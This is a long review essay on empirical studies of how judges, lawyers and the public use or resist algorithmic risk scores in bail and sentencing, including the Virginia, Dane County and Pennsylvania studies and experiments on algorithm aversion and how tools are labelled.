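Judges also seemed to use the tool less over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should reassure lawyers who fear automation bias, since judges who were starting to obey the tool blindly would have followed it more. That is reasonable, but average use can fall while some judges still follow the tool when they shouldn't.

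On paper, a second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, can only make sentences longer, because a high score raises the upper limit of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300% and a low score changes nothing. Defendants just above a cut-off got sentences 34% longer than those just below. But in the rape cases the researchers could compare over time, sentences went down overall after Virginia introduced the tool, because judges became more lenient with people who scored low, which the tool's designers had not recommended. A low score may have reassured judges about the defendant or given them political protection.

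The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* now requires the judicial officer or other responsible person to make every decision about detention, sentencing and parole. It defines artificial intelligence-based tools broadly enough to include predictive analytics. Judges were already making these decisions before the law, as the override rate shows.

### When the judge jails someone the tool would have spared

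Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar at Tulane University, examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The study bears on whether the people judges jailed against the tool's advice turned out to be dangerous. Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* calls the tool "AI software", but it appears to be the points worksheet.

Among offenders for whom the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% reoffended when the judge agreed, compared with 25.7% when the judge jailed them instead. Ho concludes that following the tool's recommendations reduces incarceration and reoffending.

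The conclusion doesn't follow from those two numbers, because judges chose whom to jail. Suppose that 1,000 people have a ticked box and that jail has no effect on whether they reoffend. For 500 of them, the judge learns something at the hearing that isn't on the worksheet, such as a relapse into heavy drug use, and these people will reoffend at a rate of 25.7%. The other 500 will reoffend at a rate of 14%. If the judge jails only the first group, the records will show exactly the gap that Ho found, even though following the tool in every case would have prevented no crimes.

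In that hypothetical court, the judge correctly identified the riskier half of a group that the tool had rated as equally risky. Ho's interpretation is that the judge made a mistake and the jail term made the offender more likely to reoffend. The same figures are consistent with either explanation or any mixture of the two.

The comparison around the cut-off avoids this problem because which side a defendant falls on depends little on what the judge learned at the hearing. Stevenson and Doleac used this comparison to measure the effect of incarceration and found that incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Part of that drop occurred because people in prison can't commit crimes outside. But the finding doesn't support the idea that jailing these defendants made them reoffend more.

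Ho also found that when the tool recommended probation, Black defendants were 6% less likely than similar white defendants to get an alternative to incarceration, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac, who found no statewide increase in racial disparities after the tool arrived. Ho compared defendants who had the same recommendation, and judges may have treated Black and white defendants just as unequally before the tool. Judges may have known things about these defendants that the data leave out, but it isn't obvious why such facts would count against Black defendants in particular.

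### A coin toss in Dane County

Randomisation is the surest way round the problem, and Dane County in Wisconsin agreed to it. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated a PSA score for every arrested person who came to a first hearing. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received the score and a recommendation. If it ended in an odd digit, the judge did not. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the trial as the first of its kind for a modern risk score. (The decision-makers were court commissioners, whom the researchers call judges.)

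The judge chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail. The county's matrix recommended a signature bond for anyone who scored 4 or less on both six-point scales and had no violence flag. The young shoplifter from the first section would barely have qualified. If he had been 22, his new-arrest score would have been 5, and the matrix would have recommended a small cash bail.

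Staff calculated the recommendation in every case, so the researchers knew how often judges' decisions differed from it even when the judges had not seen it. The percentages below come from the counts for the first 1,891 cases, published in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
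| Advice was a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Advice was cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| All cases in which the judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The advice changed the outcome of roughly one hearing in 18, though with a sample this size the true figure could be anywhere from one in 10 to one in 60. The judge agreed with the tool in three cases out of four (right-hand column), but this overstates the judge's trust in it, because the judge would have agreed in about 70% of cases without seeing the advice.

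That effect is less negligible as a share of the disagreements. Showing the advice eliminated nearly a fifth of them, close to the share in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' lay participants switched to the program's forecast. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a net change between groups of cases and the second counts individual switches.

The table also gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting override rates. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied overrode their tool at rates close to those in Dane County. But they saw the advice in every case, so nobody knows how often their decisions would have differed from it if they hadn't seen it. A high override rate for harsh recommendations may mean only that the local matrix recommends harsher conditions than local judges would choose on their own.

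Imai and colleagues could report that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions because, as the last row shows, judges set cash bail about as often with the advice as without it, but for somewhat different people. For example, 58% of people with a new-arrest score of 5 received a signature bond when the judge had no PSA, compared with 45% when the judge had one, according to the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024).

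People committed new offences at nearly the same rate with the PSA (28%) as without it (27%), and the trial found no significant difference in missed court dates, violence, days in jail or racial disparities. The judges' decisions were also no more accurate with the PSA. As mentioned earlier, the PSA's own recommendations did worse than the judges in this trial.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have ranked people poorly in Dane County, since those with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also make little difference to how people behave. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave well under cash bail and badly under a signature bond, so even a judge with perfect forecasts could have improved little.

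If either is right, a judge who gave the PSA modest weight acted sensibly. Calling that algorithm aversion would require evidence that more weight would have produced better decisions, and the trial suggests it would not have.

The design may slightly understate the tool's influence because the same decision-makers heard cases with and without the PSA. After seeing a few hundred scores, they may have learned what it tends to recommend and applied that to cases without it. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the PSA whenever the judge did, so some of the effect may have come from better arguments rather than the judge's reading of the score.

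Weaker studies report larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. A court that would otherwise have jailed 50% of its defendants would then jail 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and a court that adopts a risk tool to jail fewer people will often be trying to do so in other ways too.

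### Who changes the score before the judge sees it?

In *Overriding (In)justice*, Sarah Riley (2024) found that pretrial officers, who prepare the scores and reports, often alter a tool's result before the judge sees it. She interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia, and watched the process in eight jurisdictions. Studies of overrides, however, treat the recommendation as the tool's own work.

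Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from its sentencing worksheet, officially allows an officer to override the recommendation by giving the court a written reason. But much of officers' discretion goes unrecorded, including how they interpret the scoring rules. The tool counts a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, and one officer explained that he didn't care whether the defendant paid tax on the earnings, only whether the person's time had some structure. Another officer could read the same rule more strictly and give the same defendant a higher score.

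A defendant's score can also be missing. The Virginia tool requires an interview in jail, which jail staff have to arrange. Pretrial officers suspected that some staff, to avoid arranging interviews, reported that defendants had refused them. According to a public defender, a note that a defendant would not cooperate then counts against the defendant in court.

The PSA doesn't require an interview, but its users still have to decide which local offences count as violent. A manager in one rural county said that some counties in the state receive finished scores, others receive the nine facts and calculate the scores themselves, and others start from raw records with little guidance. The rules forbid changing how many points each fact adds, but people can still disagree about the facts.

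A judge who has seen this process may distrust a score without distrusting statistics. When a judge follows a recommendation that an officer has already rewritten, the court may record the decision as agreement with the algorithm.

### Pennsylvania: a tool that nobody could use

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument came into use in July 2020. It is another points tool, scored from 0 to 18, and being under 21 adds 5 points. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Only two of the judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case where it had made a difference. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". The state sentencing commission's own figures also showed no effect.

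The reason is largely what judges see. The commission held years of public hearings, at which critics, many of them worried about racial bias, attacked the tool. In response, the commission removed the most controversial parts one by one, including the score and a chart that compared the defendant with others. Only a small box on the sentencing form remained. It contains "Additional Information" for defendants with a low or high score and "NA" for everyone else.

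The words are advice to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which is meant to help the judge find candidates for alternatives to prison. But the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants get the same two words, so a judge can't tell from them what the forecast was. The judges also had their own habits about when to order these reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never, partly because in many counties the report contains little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to let a defendant wait "8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so".

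Other judges didn't know the tool existed. One didn't believe the county had a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Several asked to be shown where the recommendation was on the form. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Many of the judges had doubts about risk tools in general, most often that a formula can't account for a defendant's humanity. Pruss treats these doubts as secondary. The best evidence for that is that only one of the four judges who were knowledgeable supporters of risk assessment regularly consulted this tool. Some preferred a more detailed assessment that their county's probation department already supplied. More than half of all the judges wanted different information at sentencing, such as the effects of various sentences on reoffending, and one complained that the tool didn't show its calculations.

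Pruss still calls the judges' behaviour algorithm aversion, and argues that its causes are organisational. The term seems misplaced, because these judges had no forecast to weigh. They would probably also have ignored a note reading "Additional Information" from a respected colleague.

Pruss approached 86 judges and got 15 interviews, so the sample is small and selective. The judges who agreed probably knew more about risk tools than most, which makes their ignorance more striking. However, interviews are less reliable evidence of motives than of habits. A judge who dislikes algorithms may be more comfortable saying that this one is unhelpful.

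### A better forecast that lawyers left alone

The closest thing to algorithm aversion in the strict sense comes from defence lawyers. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, new software that predicted the sentence in a case. Unlike a risk score, this forecast concerns the court's decision rather than the defendant's behaviour. A good forecast should help a lawyer advise a client on whether to accept a plea offer.

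The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure whether it affected sentences.

Abrams and colleagues used interviews and a prediction quiz to identify three obstacles to lawyers' use of algorithms. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, even when its predictions were still more accurate than theirs. The software's design also raised ethical questions that made some users trust it less.

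The second obstacle is closer to algorithm aversion than anything in Kentucky, Virginia or Pennsylvania, because these defenders had access to a better forecast and preferred their own. It meets Filiz and colleagues' definition only if they knew the forecast was better. It may also be ordinary overconfidence, since the defenders might have been just as slow to consult an experienced colleague.

The first obstacle is inconvenience rather than distrust of algorithms. Busy lawyers often won't open another program and enter the facts of a case, whatever the program predicts. Green and Chen's participants relied heavily on a score, but it was already on their screen. Attitudes were also a poor guide to behaviour, both for the defenders, who were enthusiastic beforehand, and for the sceptical legal professionals in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment.

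## Why do people resist or welcome the algorithm?

The public defenders who ignored a better forecast may have been busy, overconfident, suspicious of software or worried about their clients. These motives call for different responses, and some may need no correction at all. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, name five main causes of resistance:

- a wish for agency;
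- a moral or emotional reaction to judgment by a machine;
- a belief that certain experts have special knowledge;
- ignorance of why algorithms perform well;
- a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's.

The article reviews other people's research, mostly about patients, consumers and workers. For bail and sentencing, the five causes are hypotheses that still need testing against evidence from courts.

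### The wish to stay in control

People may want to make a decision themselves even if an algorithm would make a better one. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of someone who enjoys planning a holiday and doesn't want an algorithm to do it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made algorithm aversion famous with their 2015 experiments, then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) adds that giving people a tangible sense of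 control may do more to overcome aversion than showing them how a model works.

Lack of control doesn't seem to be the main reason judges resist algorithms. They can always override advisory tools for bail and sentencing, yet most judges in Pennsylvania still ignored theirs. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to courts. The participants could make only limited changes to a good forecast, whereas a bail judge can reverse a recommendation entirely, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse choices when they did.

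The wish for control explains even less about public opinion. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that it applies when people choose between deciding for themselves and using an algorithm, not when they choose between an algorithm and another person. A poll respondent loses no control when a judge starts using a risk score. Sunstein and Gaffe also suspect that some people welcome algorithms because they dislike making decisions, which could be true of some judges.

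### Do people think a machine can make moral decisions?

Some people think that only a human should decide whether to free or imprison someone. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, tested this with parole. Half of their 240 online participants read that a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives made parole decisions. The others read that a supercomputer called CompNet made them. The committee averaged 3.42 on a five-point scale of acceptability, and CompNet averaged 1.80. The gap is 1.61 standard deviations, about three times the gap in trust between the human and AI judges in Yalcin and colleagues' second divorce experiment.

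Participants also rated the decision-maker's ability to think and plan, and its ability to feel things such as fear and compassion. CompNet scored 2.73 for thinking, compared with 3.88 for the committee, and 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.70. In Bigman and Gray's analysis, the lower ratings for thinking account for about half of the gap in acceptability, and the lower ratings for feeling for only about a tenth, although the gap in feeling ratings was larger. These shares come from correlations, and people who dislike the idea of a machine deciding may rate its mind lower for that reason.

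The story also favoured the committee. In the story, parole decisions involve the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which a computer has no obvious way to assess. The committee had relevant expertise, while CompNet was a general-purpose government machine. CompNet also decided the cases, which risk tools don't do.

People were much more open to a machine that advises than to one that decides. In a scenario about risky surgery on a child, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide whether to operate. Of these, 64 chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 chose a doctor alone, and 4 chose the computer alone. In Fine and colleagues' experiment, judges lost much less approval by consulting AI than by relying on it entirely.

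Accuracy can also change people's minds, but the comparison has to be obvious. Only 7% of participants chose the computer when it and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. In another version, each participant rated only one decision-maker and learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 for acceptability, lower than the 2.94 for a doctor with a 75% rate. A judge who reads a risk score is in much the same position as these participants, because the form doesn't show how often the judge and the tool have each been right.

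### Unusual defendants and experienced judges

People also worry that an algorithm will overlook what makes a person unique. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this worry uniqueness neglect in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people who considered themselves more unique were more reluctant to accept medical AI. The reluctance due to uniqueness neglect disappeared when the AI's care was presented as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

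Even in medicine, the preference for a human has limits. In one of the experiments, participants chose among providers that differed in price, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and whether they were human. Being human mattered slightly more than accuracy, and price mattered much less. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) stress in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh the preference for a human.

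In the Pew poll, a common objection to the parole score was that every person is different, so people worry about uniqueness neglect even on behalf of strangers. If the same psychology applied in court, defendants would have this worry but the public would not, because the public is thinking about someone else's case. The judges' comments to the National Judicial College showed that the worry also persists when the tool only advises.

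These judges may be right that they notice things a tool misses. Sunstein and Gaffe accept that belief in one's own expertise can be reasonable, but warn that it can also be motivated reasoning, because people dislike admitting that an algorithm does better. They describe IT support workers who resisted an algorithm's recommendations because they foresaw harm to other parts of the company's systems. Longer-serving workers believed their experience helped them anticipate such effects.

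In the mid-Atlantic bail data, a few judges outperformed the tool, but they were no more experienced than the rest. Confidence in one's own expertise isn't always a sign of distrust in machines, since most of the legal professionals in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment also gave little weight to an experienced judge's advice.

### Not knowing how the algorithm works

Sunstein and Gaffe illustrate the fourth cause with a program that predicts which jokes a person will find funny. It does this better than the person's friends and family by finding other people with similar tastes. Many people doubt that a program can judge humour, but they become more willing to use it once they learn why it works.

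*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that patients resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide. People may have the same illusion about judges, and trust them more for it. Yet New York's bail judges were so inconsistent that a model trained to imitate them made better decisions than they did.

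Anyone can look up the PSA's nine factors and their points, yet showing the PSA to judges in Dane County changed few of their decisions. This suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle. Understanding a tool may also encourage people to overrule it. Sunstein and Gaffe call the net effect on accuracy an open question.

### Are people harder on a machine's mistakes?

According to Sunstein and Gaffe, people tend to return to a human adviser who has given them bad advice, but are more likely to abandon an algorithm that has made a similar mistake. The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues are the best-known evidence for this.

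A tool's mistakes should reduce judges' trust in it more in bail than in sentencing because bail judges learn about failures sooner. A released defendant may miss court within weeks, while someone who gets a short sentence may reoffend years later and appear before another judge. But the use of risk tools declined both among Kentucky's bail judges and in Virginia's sentencing courts, and the court data don't show whether the tools' mistakes were the reason. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' small experiment, a program's early mistakes had no noticeable effect.

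### Why some people prefer the algorithm

The strongest reasons for welcoming an algorithm have to do with the person it would replace. Sunstein and Gaffe note that algorithms can reduce bias and random variation in judgment. They also report that people are more open to an algorithm when the alternative is a randomly chosen person rather than an expert. They cite Noah Castelo's 2023 paper "Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion".

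People who distrust judges may be the most willing to accept risk tools, but distrust of judges doesn't always lead to trust in a tool. In the Harris Poll, most respondents who had been mistreated by the justice system preferred an AI judge. But few of the Californians whom Scurich and Krauss surveyed expected a bail algorithm to reduce disparities, and differences between racial groups vary from study to study.

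People may like consistency more in bail than in sentencing. It seems fair that two defendants with the same record should have the same chance of going home before trial. But at sentencing, one may have acted out of desperation and the other out of greed, so treating them alike could seem careless. A consistent tool also doesn't guarantee consistent decisions, because judges can still differ in leniency, as they did in Virginia.

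### Does trust depend on whether the task is prediction or moral judgment?

Bail seems to require a forecast, while sentencing also requires a judgment about what someone deserves. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments that suggest why this difference might matter. People trusted algorithms more for tasks that seemed to depend on measurable facts than for tasks that seemed to depend on opinion or intuition. Online adverts for financial advice had a click rate of 1.8% when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the rates were 2.1% and 0.5%.

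Describing the same task differently can change how much people rely on an algorithm. Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help. Their measure of reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 when the researchers described stock prices as depending on numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they described prices as driven by feelings and intuition. The gap nearly disappeared among participants who read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions.

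Filiz and colleagues' experiment suggests that resistance depends more on the stakes than on whether a task is subjective. The students knew that the algorithm was more likely to succeed. Only 6 of 24 rejected it for a dating service, a typical subjective task, but 12 of 22 rejected it for assessing criminal case files. Across the three serious scenarios, 49% chose the human experts, compared with 29% across the three trivial ones. The groups were small, but perhaps people worry less about whether a task is subjective once they know how often the algorithm succeeds.

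Suppose a woman with no criminal record is charged with selling drugs. At her bail hearing, the judge first puts her chance of a new offence at 35%. That is above the 28% threshold for restrictions the judge used in the shoplifter's case, so the judge would restrict her. A risk tool then puts her chance at 15%. If the judge moves only halfway to the tool's estimate, the result is 25%, which is low enough to release her without restrictions.

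Now suppose she is convicted, and a report recommends two years in prison instead of five because of the same low score. The judge believes the forecast completely, but thinks the seriousness of the crime should count for 80% of the sentence and risk for 20%. If the crime deserves five years, the sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 years. The judge has moved 0.6 of the 3 years between the original sentence and the advice, a weight of only 0.2. In this simple model:

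weight on the sentencing advice = weight on the forecast × share of the sentence that depends on risk

A researcher who looked only at the sentence could mistake this for distrust. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* makes a similar point about research on algorithm aversion in general. Experiments usually give the human and the algorithm the same task, but in real life the human's task often includes something the algorithm can't do.

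There are other possible reasons why the score might count for less at sentencing. The table shows how researchers could test each one.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| People object to a machine influencing punishment | The same forecast counts for more when it comes from a human |
| Risk is only part of the sentencing decision | The forecast counts for equally little whoever makes it |
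| People distrust algorithms when the stakes are high | The score counts for less in a murder suspect's bail hearing than in a shoplifter's sentencing |
| People resist leniency towards the guilty | A high score that lengthens a sentence meets less resistance |
| The tool is untested for the years after a sentence | Evidence of long-term accuracy removes the difference |

No experiment has tested all of these explanations at once. The professionals in Kennedy and colleagues' study followed sentencing advice from an algorithm about as closely as advice from a judge, which fits the second explanation better than the first. They followed a probation officer's advice more closely, but that can't be because the officer was human, since the judge was too.

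Evidence from Virginia's courts counts against the third and fourth explanations. Low scores made judges more lenient even towards sex offenders, while judges resisted high scores when the defendant was young, which is the opposite of what the fourth explanation predicts.

Whether the news is good or bad may also affect people's trust in an algorithm. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* reports five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI than a human when the diagnosis was reassuring. A low risk score is also reassuring, but it is equally reassuring in both hearings, so this effect alone can't explain a difference between them.

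It isn't clear that judges trust risk tools less in sentencing than in bail decisions. Virginia's sentencing recommendation reduced the chance of jail or prison by about as much as seeing the PSA reduced how often Dane County's bail judges disagreed with it. The two measures aren't equivalent, but they don't suggest a sharp divide between sentencing and bail. The distinction between prediction and moral judgment fits people's stated attitudes better than it fits judges' behaviour.

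It also doesn't cleanly separate bail from sentencing. The tool can't determine that the threshold for restricting the woman should be 28%, because the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. And sentencing includes a forecast whenever the judge considers the risk of a new crime.

### Which objections are mistakes?

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from aversion based on preferences. A belief that judges forecast better than a tool may be false, in which case evidence can correct it. Someone who accepts that the tool forecasts better but still wants a human to decide has made no factual mistake.

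Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment gives a rough idea of how many people are in each position. When the computer and the doctor were equally successful, 93% chose the doctor, but only 28% did when the computer was clearly better. About two thirds of people would therefore give up the human for enough extra accuracy. The 28% who still chose the doctor may have had a moral objection or may not have believed the success rates.

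Several common objections to risk tools are errors of reasoning. One is rejecting a forecast because it leaves something out, even when it is more accurate than one's own. Another is assuming that a judge's reasoning is reliable because it feels familiar.

Judging a machine's errors more harshly than a person's can be reasonable or mistaken. One definition of algorithm aversion that Filiz and colleagues collected mentions a belief that human errors are random while algorithmic errors are systematic. Where that is true, a stronger reaction makes sense, because a wrongly weighted factor affects every defendant the tool scores. But if a tool gives 100 people a 20% risk of reoffending, we should expect about 20 of them to reoffend, so it is a mistake to lose trust in the tool because one of them did.

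Other objections are about justice and don't depend on accuracy, such as the view that punishment should reflect what a person did, not what similar people tend to do. Virginia's judges may have acted on such a view when they spared young defendants with high scores. These views can still do harm. Filiz and colleagues write of a "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people reject the better option most often when the consequences are most serious.

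The wish for agency is easier to defend when people bear the consequences of their own choices, as in planning a holiday, than in court, where the defendant suffers for a judge's poor forecast. A judge has a better argument for keeping control if the law makes the judge responsible for the decision, or if the decision involves more than risk.

People who object that every case is different are mistaken if they mean that statistics about other people are irrelevant to a particular defendant. The objection is defensible if they mean that the defendant should have a chance to explain unusual circumstances, but a judge can give the defendant that chance and still believe the score.

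## Does it matter how the tool is described?

A court could call the PSA a checklist, a statistical model or artificial intelligence without changing its scores. If people trust the score more under one name than another, part of their trust depends on the name rather than on how well the tool forecasts. Researchers test this by keeping the assessment the same and varying how they describe it.

### A credit analyst or a statistical model

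Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 online workers in the US ten loan applicants, each with an estimate of how likely the applicant was to repay. About half the workers read that a credit analyst had made the estimates, and the rest read that a statistical model had. After seeing each applicant, participants learned whether that person had repaid. They rated the assessor on five-point scales after each outcome and again at the end.

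The estimates were the same under both labels, and they were poor. The assessor wrongly rejected four of the eight applicants who repaid, whereas lending to all ten would have produced only two mistakes.

The table shows how far the model's ratings fell below the analyst's, in standard deviations.

| Rating | After the first error | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Fairness | 0.34 | 0.33 |
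| Interpretability | 0.30 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Willingness to use it for real loans | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The gap in interpretability is odd because participants saw the same information about both assessors and no reasoning from either. They may have assumed that they understood how an analyst thinks. The largest gap was on whether the participant's own bank should employ the assessor to approve and reject applicants, a role in which it would decide rather than advise.

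Before the first error, people rated the two labels almost the same, with no gap above 0.13. The word "model" therefore did little to lower ratings by itself, but people reacted more strongly to a model's mistakes, as they did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Bail judges would have fewer chances to react this way, because every mistake in the loan experiment was an unnecessary rejection, and courts don't see the equivalent mistake in bail, which is jailing a defendant unnecessarily.

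Mok and colleagues also varied who suffered from the mistakes. The assessor wrongly rejected two men and two women for some participants, while for the others it rejected all four women who repaid and none of the men. In this biased version, the first error lowered the model's ratings more than the analyst's, by 0.43 standard deviations for fairness and 0.71 for accuracy. In the unbiased version, the label made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that people punish an algorithm more than a human for the same bias.

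The ratings after the first error only weakly support that conclusion. Participants had seen one woman wrongly rejected by then, so they couldn't yet know there was a pattern. The model's ratings also fell further than the analyst's in the unbiased version, by 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations. With only about 45 people in each of the four groups, the difference between the two versions may be due to chance.

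The comments at the end are more relevant because participants had by then seen all ten applicants. Among the comments the researchers could classify, 8 of 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 4 of 44 about the analyst. Two people who had seen the biased analyst called the analyst fair. The final ratings of the biased analyst were similar to those of the unbiased model.

If the same holds in court, a tool with unequal error rates would lose more trust than a judge whose error rates were just as unequal. But no risk tool in use is known to be as biased as this assessor, which rejected every woman who deserved a loan. Bias is also easier to notice in a tool than in a judge. ProPublica could calculate COMPAS's error rates from public records, but nobody can do that for a judge's private estimates.

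### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"

Researchers often treat the names for these systems as interchangeable. Fine and colleagues analysed 381 judges' answers to a National Judicial College question that used "artificial intelligence", "computer programs" and "algorithms" in one sentence.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether the name matters. They randomly assigned each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms and asked them to rate what it described. On a five-point scale of competence, "artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01, "algorithm" 3.74 and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44. "Computer program" scored 4.10, about the same as AI, but people found it much more familiar.

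In a second experiment, 622 people read about a manager or a machine making a decision at work. The machine acted "autonomously without human intervention" rather than as an adviser. In one story, the decision-maker evaluated an employee's calls with customers, and in the other, it assigned an employee to check a piece of machinery. Within each story, the researchers changed only what the decision-maker was called. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

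| Decision-maker | Trust, evaluating calls | Fairness, evaluating calls | Trust, assigning checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.80 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.05 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 3.74 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 3.38 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 3.41 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 3.15 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 3.00 | 4.94 |

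Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "sophisticated statistical model" closed more than half of the gap in trust between AI and the manager when the task was evaluating calls. The statistical model was the most trusted machine for that task but the least trusted for assigning checks, so no name is best for every task. The names made no significant difference on a seven-item scale of procedural justice, perhaps because their effects on the individual items cancelled out.

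Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that a tool's name matters more when people are uneasy about a machine making the decision, because they then look for clues about what sort of machine it is. Bail and sentencing would be such decisions. Assessing a defendant is also more like evaluating an employee than like assigning maintenance work.

In the first experiment, however, the name made no significant difference on average when participants compared their machine with a human at thirteen tasks, one of which was predicting whether convicted offenders would reoffend. Asking for a direct comparison with a human may have led people to think of every machine as simply "not a human". Participants rated the machines between "slightly worse than a human" and "as good as a human" at predicting reoffending, which ranked tenth of the thirteen tasks for suitability to machines.

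The name matters for a tool like the PSA because people who hear it called "AI" may expect something more capable and may also trust it less. A defence lawyer who hears "AI" might not realise that anyone can check the score by hand. Polls and experiments that use the term "AI" for court tools may also understate how acceptable people would find a points score. There is no simple way to correct for this, because the effect of the name changes with the task and Langer and colleagues didn't test "checklist" or "points score".

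Human-like wording seems to matter less than the tool's name. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) gave 954 people either human-like or plain descriptions of fictitious AI systems. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems with human-like descriptions, although the effect may vary by product type.

### A message for judges

A court that introduces a tool can choose how to present it to its judges. For *Judging AI*, Fine (2025) recruited 317 judges from across the US through the National Judicial College and randomly assigned each to read a message that AI enhances the judge's professional role, a message that it improves efficiency, or a neutral text.

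Judges who read the role message gave AI higher ratings than the others did. Fine measured the effects with η² (eta squared), which is the share of all the variation in the ratings that the choice of message accounts for:

η² = variation between the groups' averages ÷ total variation

An η² of 0 would mean that all three groups had the same average rating, and an η² of 1 would mean that judges who read the same message all gave the same rating. The first column of figures below comes from *Judging AI*. The other two are conversions that assume groups of equal size, bell-shaped ratings and no difference between the efficiency and neutral messages.

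| Rating | η² | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that a judge who read the role message gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | .02 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Perceived usefulness | .06 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Intention to adopt | .04 | 0.43 | 62% |

If the message had no effect, the last column would be 50%. The effect on trust is small, and close to the smallest that a study with 317 judges could distinguish from chance. The effect on perceived usefulness is medium-sized by the usual rules of thumb, but 94% of the variation in those ratings was unrelated to the message.

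It is unclear whether the message would change how judges treat a risk score, because a judge who intends to adopt AI may be thinking of software that finds precedents. Fine asked about AI in eight legal contexts, and judges trusted it more for research and educational tasks than for bail, sentencing or parole.

Judges' earlier experience with AI was the strongest predictor of their answers, especially of their intention to adopt it. Training might therefore influence judges more than a message would, but judges who like AI are also more likely to have tried it.

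The role message works, but it would presumably raise trust in a bad tool as much as in a good one, because it contains no evidence about any particular tool's accuracy.

### Would the public follow the judges?

Courts might also hope that people will accept a tool once they hear that judges trust it. In an online survey of about 150 people, those who thought judges trusted AI also trusted it more themselves. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh's later experiment found the same link. Survey participants used seven-point scales to rate their own trust in AI for five uses in court, and how much they thought judges trusted AI. They were more comfortable with AI helping to set fines and fees than helping to decide bail eligibility, and least comfortable with it helping to set sentence length.

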